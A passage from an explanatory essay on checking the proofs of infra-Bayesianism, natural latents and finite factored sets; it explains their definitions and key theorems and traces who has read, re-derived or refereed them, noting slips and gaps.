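# Who can check the proofs in infra-Bayesianism, natural latents and finite factored sets

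## The three formalisms and what there is to check

Infra-Bayesianism, natural latents and finite factored sets are mathematical frameworks for studying agents, which are systems such as people, animals and AI programs that form beliefs about the world and act on them. They belong to agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research in which researchers try to define exactly what it means to believe something, learn it or share a concept. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making for an agent too small to hold a true model of its world. The theory of natural latents gives conditions under which two agents with different models of the same data must have a concept in common. Finite factored sets are a tool for inferring from statistics which facts came before others.

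The three formalisms have little to do with each other mathematically. In all three cases, though, one or two people built the formalism, much of the work first appeared as forum posts, and few outsiders can follow the proofs. Anyone who wants to rely on one of the theorems has to establish exactly what the theorem is, then find out who checked it and how.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism dates from August 2020, when Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy began a series of forum posts on it with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Filan (2021), who interviewed Kosoy for the podcast AXRP, introduced her as a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with more than 15 years in software engineering. adamShimi, who found the series very dense, identifies Diffractor as Alexander Appel in a rewrite of it. By their own account, Kosoy supplied almost all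 of the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote everything up and filled out the proof sketches.

Kosoy and Appel aim to address a weakness in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, gives each one a probability, and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. The strongest guarantees that this works assume that the true environment is on the list, which learning theorists call realizability. In the real world this assumption fails almost by definition, since the world contains the agent itself and perhaps other agents that are even more complicated. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent can then become confidently mistaken, and how its losses relative to the best policy can grow without limit. Kosoy and Appel propose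 that an agent that may never learn the whole environment can still learn some property of it (that every other bit in a stream is 0, say) and stay uncommitted about the rest.

To stay uncommitted, the agent holds a set of probability distributions, where a Bayesian holds one. If an urn contains 100 balls, all red or black, and at most 25 are red, the chance of drawing red could be anything from 0 to 1/4, and the agent has no view on which values in that range are more likely. Such a set is a credal set if it is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (any mixture of two members is also a member). The idea is much older than infra-Bayesianism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes its long history.

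The agent chooses by a worst-case rule. It computes each option's expected payoff under the least favourable distribution in the set, then takes the option with the highest result. A ticket that pays 1 if the ball is red has a worst-case value of 0, and one that pays 1 if the ball is black has a worst-case value of 0.75. The agent would therefore take a guaranteed 0.1 over the red ticket. A Bayesian who spread her belief evenly over probabilities of red from 0 to 1/4 would value the red ticket at 0.125 and choose it over the 0.1.

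So far this is ordinary imprecise probability. The new part concerns what happens when the agent observes something, which Kosoy and Appel motivate with a game. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and calls "heads" or "tails". One of two payoff rules applies, but the agent has no idea which. Under COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails; when the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for calling tails and 0 for calling heads. An agent that always calls tails averages 0.5 under COPY and 0.75 under REVERSE HEADS, so it is guaranteed an average of at least 0.5. An agent that names the true side averages 1 and 0.25, so it is guaranteed only 0.25. The right plan before the toss is therefore to always call tails.

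Now suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent discards the tails branch, each call earns 1 under one payoff rule and 0 under the other. Both calls look equally good, so the agent no longer has a reason to stick to its plan. The fix is to attach a number b to each distribution, equal to the expected payoff from the branches that the observation eliminated. Given the plan to call tails on tails, b is 0.5 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. With those amounts added, calling heads guarantees 0.25 and calling tails guarantees 0.5, the same as before the toss.

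The general version of this bookkeeping is the main technical novelty. An a-measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ a scale factor and b the offset. In the notation of Aryal and colleagues, who programmed a finite version of the theory, its value for a payoff function f is λE_μ[f] + b. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets certain regularity conditions, and its value for f is the lowest value that any member gives. When the agent observes an event L (written as a function equal to 1 on the event and 0 off it), each member changes as follows:

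(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)f))

The update rule keeps the surviving branches in the measure, moves the payoff from the eliminated ones into b, and then rescales. If only one member of the set matters, it reduces to Bayes' rule. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* states that infradistributions generalize credal sets, which generalize probability distributions.

Most of the rest depends on a duality theorem. An infradistribution gives every gamble f a price, which is its worst-case value. These prices vary continuously with the gamble, a gamble is never priced below one that pays less everywhere, and the constant payoffs 0 and 1 are priced at 0 and 1. The prices are also concave, which means that a mixture of gambles is never priced below the corresponding average of their separate prices. (In the urn, half a red ticket plus half a black one pays 0.5 whatever happens, so its price is 0.5, while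 the average of the two separate prices is 0.375.) Conversely, by the duality theorem, any price list with these properties comes from an infradistribution, and from only one, provided that one fills out the set with every member that could never lower a worst case. A mathematician can therefore work with either the set or the prices, whichever is easier, without losing information.

### Finite factored sets

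Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, showed how to draw conclusions about cause and effect, and so about order in time, from statistical data. His method requires a list of variables. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, points out that the conclusions depend heavily on this list. For example, a doctor who has misidentified a symptom may reason from the wrong variables. Garrabrant wanted to start with only a finite set of possible worlds and a probability for each.

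Suppose there are four worlds, numbered 0 to 3. A variable is a way of sorting them into groups, for example {0, 1} and {2, 3}. A factorization is a collection of variables such that picking one group from each always leaves exactly one world. The variable above forms a factorization with the variable that sorts the worlds into {0, 2} and {1, 3}. If the worlds are written in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11, these two factors are the first digit and the second digit. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one chosen factorization. Garrabrant counts 4 possible factorizations for a set of four worlds, 61 for six, 1,681 for eight and 13,638,241 for twelve, but only one when the number of worlds is prime.

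The factors determine the time order of variables. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors from which one can compute it. The history of the first digit is just that digit. The history of parity, the variable {0, 3} against {1, 2} that records whether the two digits agree, contains both digits. Garrabrant defines X to be before Y if the history of X is contained in the history of Y, and calls X and Y orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. So the two digits are orthogonal, and each is before parity. These relations depend on the factorization. If the factors are instead the first digit and parity, then both are before the second digit, because computing it takes both.

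Inference from data also requires orthogonality given a third variable Z. To define this, we recompute the histories of X and Y within each group of worlds that share a value of Z. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if their recomputed histories are disjoint in every group. Conditioning can link factors to each other. Within the group {00, 11}, where the digits agree, one cannot change the first digit without changing the second, so the history of either digit now includes both factors. The digits are therefore not orthogonal given parity, even though they are orthogonal without conditioning.

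By the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets, X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when they are independent given Z in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. A finite calculation about groups and factors therefore settles a question about infinitely many distributions. Garrabrant proves the theorem using what he calls characteristic polynomials. It plays the same role as d-separation, the criterion Pearl uses to read independence off the arrows in the diagrams that serve as his models. The theorem is useful because someone who knows which variables are independent of which can work backwards to rule out factorizations, and with them orders in time. The paper does not cover infinite sets, and many of its key results require finiteness.

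### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell gave the first full account of natural latents in a December 2023 forum post, *Natural Latents: The Math*. A latent is a variable, such as temperature, that someone adds to a model to explain or summarize the variables they observe. In a gas at equilibrium, the microscopic states of two well-separated chunks are very nearly independent once one knows the temperature and pressure (mediation), and one can estimate both quantities precisely from either chunk alone (redundancy). A latent with both properties is natural.

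Measuring how nearly a latent has the properties requires some information theory. The entropy H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) is the average uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is how much learning Y reduces the average uncertainty about X. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Λ) = H(X|Λ) − H(X|Y,Λ) is the reduction for someone who already knows Λ. This reduction is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Λ.

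These quantities are based on the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler), D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)), which measures how badly the distribution Q approximates the true distribution P. It is not symmetric, since it is 0.737 bits with a fair coin as P and the nine-in-ten coin as Q, but 0.531 bits with the two swapped. In a later paper, *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) measure every approximation in the theory by a KL divergence between the actual distribution and one in which the desired independence holds exactly. For the independence of X and Y given Λ, that divergence equals I(X;Y|Λ).

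The conditions for a natural latent Λ over two observed variables X and Y, up to an error ε, are therefore these:

- Mediation: I(X;Y|Λ) ≤ ε. Given the latent, X and Y have almost nothing more to do with each other.
- Redundancy from X: I(Λ;Y|X) ≤ ε. Someone who knows X learns almost nothing more about the latent from Y.
- Redundancy from Y: I(Λ;X|Y) ≤ ε. The same with X and Y exchanged.

A latent that meets these conditions may contain noise. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives the example of 1,000 flips of a biased coin. The coin's bias is a natural latent, but so is the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on a certain day in 2033, because the rainfall is independent of the flips and so violates none of the conditions. Two agents' natural latents could therefore differ in most of their content. To exclude such noise, the deterministic version keeps the mediation condition but replaces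 the redundancy conditions with H(Λ|X) ≤ ε and H(Λ|Y) ≤ ε, so either variable alone must leave almost no uncertainty about the latent. These conditions are stricter because I(Λ;Y|X) never exceeds H(Λ|X). A latent that satisfies only the weaker conditions is called a stochastic natural latent.

An example with two bits shows how the mediation and redundancy conditions can conflict. Let X be a fair bit, and let Y equal X except with probability 0.1. Then H(X|Y) = 0.469 and I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531. A constant latent is perfectly redundant but explains none of the dependence between X and Y, so its mediation error is the full 0.531 bits. A latent that copies X mediates perfectly, but Y predicts it imperfectly, so its redundancy error is H(X|Y) = 0.469 bits. A compromise is a hidden fair bit of which X and Y are both noisy copies, each wrong with probability about 0.053. This model reproduces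 the joint distribution of X and Y exactly. All errors in the table are in bits.

| Latent | I(X;Y\|Λ) | I(Λ;Y\|X) | I(Λ;X\|Y) | H(Λ\|X) | H(Λ\|Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of X | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Hidden bit | 0 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

The hidden bit has the lowest total error of the three candidates under the stochastic conditions (0.342) but the highest under the deterministic conditions (0.596), where the copy of X has the lowest (0.469). None of the three is a good natural latent, and *Natural Latents: The Math* warns that many distributions have no good one.

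The central theorem is called "Mediator Determines Redund". A redund is any latent that satisfies the deterministic redundancy conditions. If Λ mediates between X and Y, and Λ′ is a redund over X and Y, then Λ determines Λ′. Intuitively, Λ is like a pipe between X and Y. Information that is fully present at both ends must have come through the pipe, so it must be in Λ too.

The proof is short. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, build it from one lemma: if X leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ′, one can hang a copy of Λ′ on X in any diagram of independences, at a cost of at most ε in the diagram's error. Start with the diagram in which Λ separates X from Y, whose error is ε_med. Hang one copy of Λ′ on X and another on Y, at a cost of ε_red each. Then drop X and Y. What remains is Λ with a copy of Λ′ on either side, and the error of that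 diagram is H(Λ′|Λ). So

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails had the majority, then does the same again. The bias mediates between the two batches exactly. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, so by the theorem the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave tightening this bound to 0.058 as an exercise. One can do it by keeping the two redundancy errors separate, because the first batch determines its own majority with no error.

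Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X and Y, and each has a latent that mediates between X and Y. If Alice's latent is natural in the deterministic sense, it is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he chose. Conversely, if Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could have chosen, it is natural in that sense. Bob could have chosen X or Y, since each trivially mediates, so Alice's latent must be a function of X and also of Y.

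In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a theorem that would close the remaining gap between the stochastic and deterministic versions. They claimed that if a good stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one whose errors are larger by at most a constant factor, but their proof contained a false step.

### Four questions for a checker

The question "Is this result right?" can mean at least four things, and people who vouch for a theorem often mean only one of them.

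One thing to check is whether the proof is valid, meaning that each step follows from the ones before it. Intuition is a poor substitute for this check, even when it comes from the people who built the theory, as the pipe picture shows. In the stochastic setting, the corresponding claim is that Λ should carry everything the observed variables reveal about Λ′. Let A and B be independent fair bits, let X record whether they differ, and let Y be a constant. Take Λ = A and Λ′ = B. Given A, X and Y are independent, and neither X nor Y reveals anything about B, so every condition in the pipe picture holds. But the claim fails, because A alone gives no information about B, while A and X together determine it. *Natural Latents: The Math* adds a further assumption to exclude cases like this, and a reader who relied on the picture would not have seen that it was needed.

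A reader can check whether a theorem matches the summary people give of it. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets concerns independence in every distribution that respects the factors. A reader could easily shorten that to "independent variables are orthogonal", which is false. If both digits in the four-world example are fair, the first digit and parity are independent, although their histories overlap. If the second digit is biased, they are no longer independent. The word "determined" in the natural latents papers is also easy to misread. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines it in a footnote as low conditional entropy and does not promise that it holds in any other sense. Low entropy can be very different from being easy to guess. A variable that one can guess correctly 99% of the time still has about 10 bits of entropy if, in the remaining 1% of cases, it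 is spread evenly over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ values.

Checking a proof includes checking the results it cites, because an error in a cited lemma can undermine a proof whose own steps are valid. The guarantee about Alice and Bob depends on Mediator Determines Redund, which depends on the lemma about hanging copies. Software can depend on cited results too. The program that Aryal and colleagues wrote stores only certain extreme points of each infradistribution. This is safe because, by a result they cite from Appel's 2020 posts, the remaining points never affect a worst case.

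One can also check whether the definitions fit real agents. A theorem can be valid, well summarized and soundly based, and still describe nothing that anyone will build or meet. One reader who reviewed *Natural Latents: The Math* admired it but noted that the two learners must have access to the same or very similar low-level observations and must have arrived at the same beliefs about them. The reader added that the authors seemed to have had trouble building useful applications. For infra-Bayesianism, one can ask whether a sensible agent would plan for the worst case, and for finite factored sets, whether worlds have independent factors at all.

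Questions of fit require experiments and arguments about what agents are like. One could reasonably think these questions matter more than correctness, but they are hard to discuss while the theorem itself is in doubt. Proof-checking addresses only validity, wording and dependence, whether it is done by a careful reader or with Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step.

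## Finding out who has read and re-derived a result

Before working through a proof, a checker can find out whether someone else has already done so. Upvotes and citations are the easiest evidence to count, but neither shows that anyone has read the proof. Much of this work appeared on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where a vote takes one click and established users' votes carry extra weight, so a post's score isn't the number of people who voted for it. A citation shows that somebody thought a result was relevant, but people often cite theorems they know only from an abstract.

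Better evidence is work that a person could hardly have produced without following the argument, such as a question about one particular condition, a solved exercise, a proof rewritten in more detail or a counterexample to a neighbouring claim. Which part of the theory the person covered also matters, since someone can know the definitions well without reading the proofs. So does how closely they worked with the authors. A student who asks the author about every hard step will probably find the unclear passages, but may accept a confident answer about a step that is wrong. Co-authors take public responsibility for a whole paper but often divide the work. Referees are usually anonymous, and a publication record rarely shows how many pages of proof they checked.

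For natural latents, the readers to look for are Gillen and Harwood, whom the next section discusses. The traces below concern infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets.

### Comments on the original infra-Bayesian posts

Kosoy and Appel wrote for readers who know topology and linear algebra, and they explained the functional analysis as they went. Topology deals with closeness and limits. Functional analysis applies linear algebra to spaces whose points are functions or measures. The example of an urn with 100 balls can be worked out without either subject, but an agent that never stops acting has infinitely many possible histories, and a belief about them is a point in an infinite-dimensional space. In such a space, a sequence can converge under one definition of convergence but not under another.

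Kosoy and Appel originally opened the basic theory with a definition based on the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which compares two measures by the largest difference in the values they give to any payoff function that lies between −1 and 1 and has slope at most 1. They later deleted the definition and added a note that the right concept was weak convergence, which requires the value of every continuous payoff function to converge.

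The two concepts agree for probability distributions but differ for signed measures, which the theory also uses and which can be negative in places. On the interval from 0 to 1, put weight n at the point 1/n² and weight −n at 0. A function with slope at most 1 changes by at most 1/n² between those points, so this measure is within n × 1/n² = 1/n of zero in the metric, and the sequence converges to zero. But the integral of the continuous function √x is n × 1/n = 1 for every measure in the sequence. The theory allows √x as a payoff, so the metric was the wrong choice.

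Kosoy and Appel also warned readers that the proof sections are hard. They offered a group readthrough on a Discord server, where one of them would answer questions. A search found no record of who attended or which proofs they covered, so the offer is not evidence that anyone read or re-derived the proofs.

Some comments on the posts engage with specific steps. One reader asked about sa-measures, which are pairs (m, b) in which m may be negative in places as long as b is large enough to make up for it. The reader wanted to know why they were introduced when a later condition brings one back to ordinary a-measures, a question that requires understanding what the condition does. Appel replied that sa-measures give a clean way to say that a set already contains every member that could be added without changing its worst cases. He also admitted that he and Kosoy had changed their minds about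 three times over how to fill out the sets.

Another reader asked whether an agent with three bell curves for a train's position just updates each curve when a measurement arrives. It doesn't, because updating a set of distributions generally produces offsets as well as distributions. This reader had understood the motivation but not yet the update rule.

A third reader tried the rule on Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues someone stranded in the desert only if he predicts that they will pay once they reach the city. The reader got stuck because they treated a branch that the update eliminates as having infinite value. Appel replied that the branch keeps its ordinary value, which is 0 for dying in the desert. In his version, the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time, and surviving is worth 0.4 to someone who pays and 0.5 to someone who does not. A policy of paying is then worth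 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

In the same reply, Appel described a weakness in the translation needed to get a practical learning algorithm. In the translated problem, each environment fixes the driver's prediction, and an agent that proves the prediction wrong collects a special reward called Nirvana. If Nirvana is worth 100, the values are again 0.396 and 0.005. If it is worth 1, paying is worth only 0.01, because the worst case is now the driver who predicted a refusal and picked the agent up by mistake. The agent still narrowly makes the right choice, but Appel wrote that one can construct problems in which it chooses wrongly. Anyone relying on the translated form should know this, but it is recorded in a comment thread.

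These three readers tested definitions and an example, but none reported checking a proof. Another commenter recalled reading the first four posts before "bouncing off". The lack of reported checks matters less for the first three theorems of the basic theory, which Kosoy and Appel describe as fairly elementary. They expect that somebody has already proved them in more generality in convex analysis, so a checker can look for them in a textbook. A checker can't do that for the offsets, the update rule and the connection to reinforcement learning, which Kosoy and Appel claim as new.

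### Exercises as evidence of reading

*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) gives the clearest sign that outsiders have re-derived part of infra-Bayesianism. Appel, who posts as Diffractor, wrote the exercises so that readers could invent most of the basic theory for themselves. He credits Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen with improving them dramatically, and names Viktoria Malyasova as the most prominent of several people who tested the problems and sent in solutions and feedback. These four people worked on the mathematics in detail.

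The sheet builds up to the duality between infradistributions and prices, starting in one dimension. If only one outcome is possible, a payoff is a single number x. An a-measure is then a straight line λx + b, where neither λ nor b is negative, and the price of x under a set of a-measures is the height of the lowest line at x. With the lines x and 0.5 + 0.2x, for example, the price of 0.5 is 0.5 and the price of 1 is 0.7. In the exercises, the reader proves that a function is the lower edge of some collection of such lines, with slopes no greater than 1, exactly when it is concave, never decreases, is not negative at 0, and never changes by more than x does. In later problems, x becomes a payoff function over many outcomes, and the lines become measures with offsets.

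In the comments on *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, one reader posted solutions to most of the sheet, skipping parts that seemed to repeat earlier problems. At the end of the solutions, the reader recognized that the construction amounts to worst-case selection. Another reader gave their own short proof that the lower edge has the four properties. Readers also reported typos and unclear definitions, and one pointed out that the sheet used "affine" for mixtures that mathematicians would normally call convex.

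The long set of solutions also has a slip. To separate a point from a closed convex set, the reader uses the closest point in the set to build a linear function equal to 1 at the outside point. The reader then concludes that the function is negative on the whole set, but it equals 0 at the closest point. The separation still works because the function is never positive on the set. Slips like this are normal in worked solutions, and they are a reason to treat the thread as evidence that someone followed the argument rather than as a finished proof.

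The post has a score of 64 on the Alignment Forum, and its comments contain one long set of solutions and one separate proof. Most forum mathematics has no visible re-derivations. These two cover only the foundations, which Appel describes as a bit distant from much of the later work.

### A second proof of the same proposition

Diffractor and Vanessa later added a note to their introduction saying they no longer recommend the original sequence to beginners, partly because its notation is obsolete. They recommend *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* by Brittany Gelb instead. Gelb re-proves several of the original results and identifies the original proposition each one corresponds to, so a checker can compare the two proofs.

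One of these propositions guarantees that a best policy exists. A policy π specifies the agent's action after every possible history. A law Λ assigns each policy a set Λ(π) of probability distributions over the histories that might follow. The agent's loss g(π) may also depend on the policy. According to the proposition, the worst-case expected loss E_Λ(π)[g(π)] varies continuously with π. Since the space of policies is compact, a continuous function on it reaches its minimum, so some policy has the lowest worst-case expected loss. Without continuity, there might be an endless sequence of ever better policies and no best one.

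The proof is difficult because π appears in both the set of distributions and the loss. The original proof, which Gelb identifies as that of Proposition 5 in one of the proof sections, handles this in three phases. Gelb turns the first phase into a separate lemma. In it, the policies πₙ approach π, and the loss changes from g(πₙ) to g(π) while the set Λ(πₙ) stays fixed. The worst case over a fixed set changes by at most the largest difference between the two losses on any history, and that difference shrinks to zero.

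She then combines phases two and three into a direct argument in which the loss stays fixed at g(π) and the set changes:

- The limit cannot be too low. Take the distribution in Λ(π) that gives the highest expected loss. Because the sets converge, some sequence of distributions, one from each Λ(πₙ), approaches it. The worst case over Λ(πₙ) is at least as bad as the loss under that sequence's member.
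- The limit cannot be too high. Take the worst distribution in each Λ(πₙ). By compactness, some subsequence of these converges, and its limit belongs to Λ(π). The worst case over Λ(π) is therefore at least as bad as the limit.

Both halves are correct, and a reader with one course in analysis can follow them. Gelb also proves preliminaries, such as the compactness of the space of infinite histories. But she treats only crisp laws, the theory's term for laws whose beliefs are plain sets of probability distributions without offsets. Her proof therefore confirms the idea of the original argument in this special case, and someone who needs the version with offsets still has to read the original.

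Gelb's proof of another result, Proposition 12 in the original, keeps one equation and otherwise argues differently. A family of policies learns a collection of laws if its regret on each law goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient. The proposition is that if some family learns the collection, and a prior gives every law in it a positive probability, then any family that is optimal for the prior also learns the collection. Gelb supposes that a family of policies fails to learn some law, writes down the nonzero limit of its regret on that law, and derives a contradiction. But a regret that does not go to zero may oscillate and have no limit.

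The gap is easy to close. If the regret does not go to zero, it stays above some positive number c along a sequence of increasingly patient agents. If the law has prior probability p, the average regret under the prior is at least pc along that sequence, while the lowest achievable average goes to zero. The policies therefore cannot be optimal.

A supporting lemma about the space of policies has a smaller slip. It takes the product over infinite histories, which would make the lemma false, when policies act on finite ones. Neither problem affects the results, but they show that a re-proof needs checking too.

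Gelb thanks Kosoy and Marcus Ogren for comments on her draft, so she is not a fully independent check by the standard used here. She did write out the arguments herself, though, and in places found different ones.

### What readers could not make work

*Infra-Bayesian Logic* was written by people who tried to extend the theory and got stuck. They did the research during SERI MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and thank Kosoy for providing ideas and reading drafts. She had proposed a logic whose predicates stand for infra-Bayesian beliefs. With such a logic, one could measure how complicated a hypothesis is by the length of its description, so that an agent could give simple hypotheses more weight.

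They wanted the operations of the logic to be continuous, but found that "and" is not. Believing P and Q means keeping only what is compatible with both, so "and" is intersection. Let Q be the belief that a quantity is exactly 0, and let Pₙ be the belief that it is exactly 1/n. As n grows, Pₙ approaches Q, but "Pₙ and Q" is a contradiction for every n. Replacing Pₙ with its limit gives "Q and Q", which is just Q, so the result jumps from a contradiction to a consistent belief. They found similar jumps in two other operations, including the one that carries a belief backwards through a function.

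They then tried several repairs:

- They allowed discontinuous operations. Carrying a belief back through two functions in turn could then give a different answer from carrying it back through the two combined, and the logic depends on those being the same. Weaker forms of continuity led to the same trouble.
- They changed the definition of a belief so that a belief in one exact value also had to give some weight to nearby values. Pₙ and Q now overlap, and "and" becomes continuous. It can still stretch distances by a factor larger than 1, though. If one operation can stretch them by a factor C, then k operations in a row can stretch them by Cᵏ, so no single limit covers every formula.
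- They measured distances between pairs differently. That caused problems for the operation that copies an input, which the logic needs in order to express that two functions are equal.

A restricted logic over finite sets works and covers all the examples in the article. The authors say it is unclear whether the obstacles are mostly technical or a sign of something deeper. They also could not prove that one of their operations is measurable, a weaker requirement than continuity.

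The failure concerns a proposed extension and does not refute a theorem from the 2020 posts. It is strong evidence that the authors read the work closely, since they had to know the definitions well enough to find where the definitions fail. They also wrote their own short proof that the space of beliefs in their version is compact, and they cite a proposition from the original sequence as the counterpart for infradistributions. They would be good people to ask first to check a proof about infradistributions.

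### Refereed infra-Bayesian papers

Referees have examined a newer part of the program, on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, then sees an outcome and collects a reward. Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives each arm a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. In one of her examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. The total number of leisure trips from a neighbourhood is steady on average, but people divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. The agent can learn the total, but it assumes the worst about how the trips are divided.

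Let V be the highest average reward that any one arm could guarantee if the agent knew the true hypothesis. The regret after N rounds is

N·V − (expected total reward).

Kosoy proves that her algorithm's regret, its total shortfall over N rounds, grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on total regret grows roughly tenfold, so the bound on average regret per round falls to about a tenth.

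The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* received the paper in November 2024 and a revision in April 2025, and published it in July 2025, with Kevin Jamieson as editor. The paper is 75 pages long, and the appendix with the proof of the regret bound begins on page 20. The record does not show who the referees were or how much of the appendix they read.

In the acknowledgments, Kosoy thanks Eran Malach for reading drafts and suggesting improvements to Sections 1 and 2, which contain the introduction and the setting but no part of the main proof. She thanks Felix Harder for solving a related technical question. She also thanks Appel and her own spouse, Ogren, for reading drafts and finding errors. This is direct evidence that someone read the drafts critically before publication, though both of these readers were close to Kosoy.

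At least one small slip survived refereeing. Kosoy writes P_H for the set of strategies that nature may use under hypothesis H, then defines regret as a minimum over P_K, which she has not introduced. The meaning is clear from the context, but the slip is in the paper's central definition, so refereeing does not guarantee that anyone has checked every symbol.

The proof depends on a volume argument that a reader can check separately. The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the data. When the outcomes conflict clearly enough with its current preferred hypothesis, it discards every hypothesis outside a thin slice, and the set becomes narrower in one direction by a factor that depends on its dimension D. By Kosoy's lemma, if the slice is D + 1 times narrower, at most 1 − 1/e² of the volume remains, or about 86%. She proves this by comparing two cones with the same tip, one of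 which is the other enlarged by a factor of 1 + 2/D. Their volumes differ by a factor of (1 + 2/D)ᴰ, which is never more than e². In one dimension, the set is an interval and the slice is half of it, so 50% remains, well within the bound.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, reach a similar √N bound for the same kind of problem by adapting the decision-estimation coefficient, an existing measure of how much an agent must lose while it cannot yet tell the remaining hypotheses apart. With credal sets, telling hypotheses apart only works in one direction. Data from an urn with exactly 10% red balls could also come from an urn known only to have at most 25% red balls. But data from the second urn might not fit the first, since the second might have 20% red balls. Appel and Kosoy therefore replace the usual symmetric distance with one that measures how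 nearly one set fits inside the other. Their bound grows in proportion to the dimension Z of the class of hypotheses, an improvement on Z² in the earlier paper.

The Conference on Learning Theory published this paper by Appel and Kosoy in 2025. It takes up 83 pages of the proceedings, and again the record includes no referee's name or report. In the comments on the forum announcement, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, one person said the paper was apparently a major result and asked for more exposition. The reply was that the first 13 pages explain all the results and "the rest is just proofs". A checker can learn nothing about those proofs from the praise.

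A third derivation, in Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), covers a special case. They look for a polynomial-time algorithm, a problem that both earlier papers left open. Their learner stores its information about the feasible outcomes as an ellipsoid, which it enlarges when new averages fall outside. In a simple version, the learner plays each arm for a block of n rounds, which reduces the noise in the average to about 1/√n. The regret over T rounds is then of order n + T/√n, and setting n = T^(2/3) makes both terms T^(2/3). A more elaborate version reduces the regret to √T.

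Kosoy is an author of all three papers, so they are not independent checks of each other. But their methods differ enough that a mistake in one proof would be unlikely to recur in the next, and Vinayak Pathak is a new author on the proofs. Kosoy's general theorem can also be compared with outside work on ordinary linear bandits, which are a special case of her setting. Other researchers had already shown that no algorithm can achieve regret better than √T there. The best known upper bound for that case is D√N, where D is now the number of dimensions of the bandit problem, while Kosoy's theorem gives D²√N. Her bound is weaker than the known one and does not contradict it. If it had been below the known lower bound, there would have to be an error.

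These papers also show that a citation can misstate a theorem, even when an author cites her own work. Kosoy and Pathak write that the 2025 paper established a regret of Θ(√T), which would mean that √T is exact up to a constant factor. But that paper's theorem is only an upper bound, and it has additional logarithmic factors.

The main limitation for someone relying on infra-Bayesianism as a whole is that the referees saw only part of it. All three papers define beliefs as credal sets, without offsets, so they don't use the update rule that distinguishes infra-Bayesianism from older work on imprecise probability. A search found no refereed proof of the general duality theorem or of the results about the update rule. The exercise sheet is still the best evidence that outsiders have read the duality theorem.

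### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant wrote *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* alone. Three years later he returned to the theory in *Factored Space Models* (2024) with five co-authors, Matthias Georg Mayer, Magdalena Wache, Leon Lang, Sam Eisenstat and Holger Dell. Its central theorem has the same form as his fundamental theorem, with orthogonality renamed "structural independence". They present it as a generalization of the classical theorem about Pearl's d-separation.

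The theory of finite factored sets emphasizes variables that are exact functions of other variables, which causal diagrams handle badly. Suppose A is a coin toss, B is a perfect record of it, and C is a report of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Given B, A provides no further information about C, so a diagram that shows every independence cannot have an arrow between A and C. Given A, B provides no further information about C either, so the diagram cannot have an arrow between B and C. This leaves C unconnected to anything even though it depends on the coin, so no diagram can represent all of these relationships.

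The example causes no trouble when the two factors are the coin and the error in the report. B is constant among worlds that share a value of A, so its history given A is empty. The history of C given A contains only the error. The two histories don't overlap, so B and C are orthogonal given A, as they should be.

Five people have therefore co-authored a theorem of this kind with Garrabrant, which is considerably better evidence than one author's word. But work co-authored with him is not an independent check of the 2021 proof. A search found no refereed version of the 2021 paper, no published list of corrections to it, and no line-by-line check by someone who has not since written with Garrabrant. The lack of corrections could mean that the proof has no errors or that few people have gone through it.

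Some of the 2021 paper is easy to re-derive. Garrabrant's counts of factorizations follow from a short argument. To factor a set of n worlds into factors of given sizes, give each world a distinct set of coordinates, which one can do in n! ways. Then divide by the number of ways to rename the values within each factor and to swap factors of equal size. Twelve worlds give

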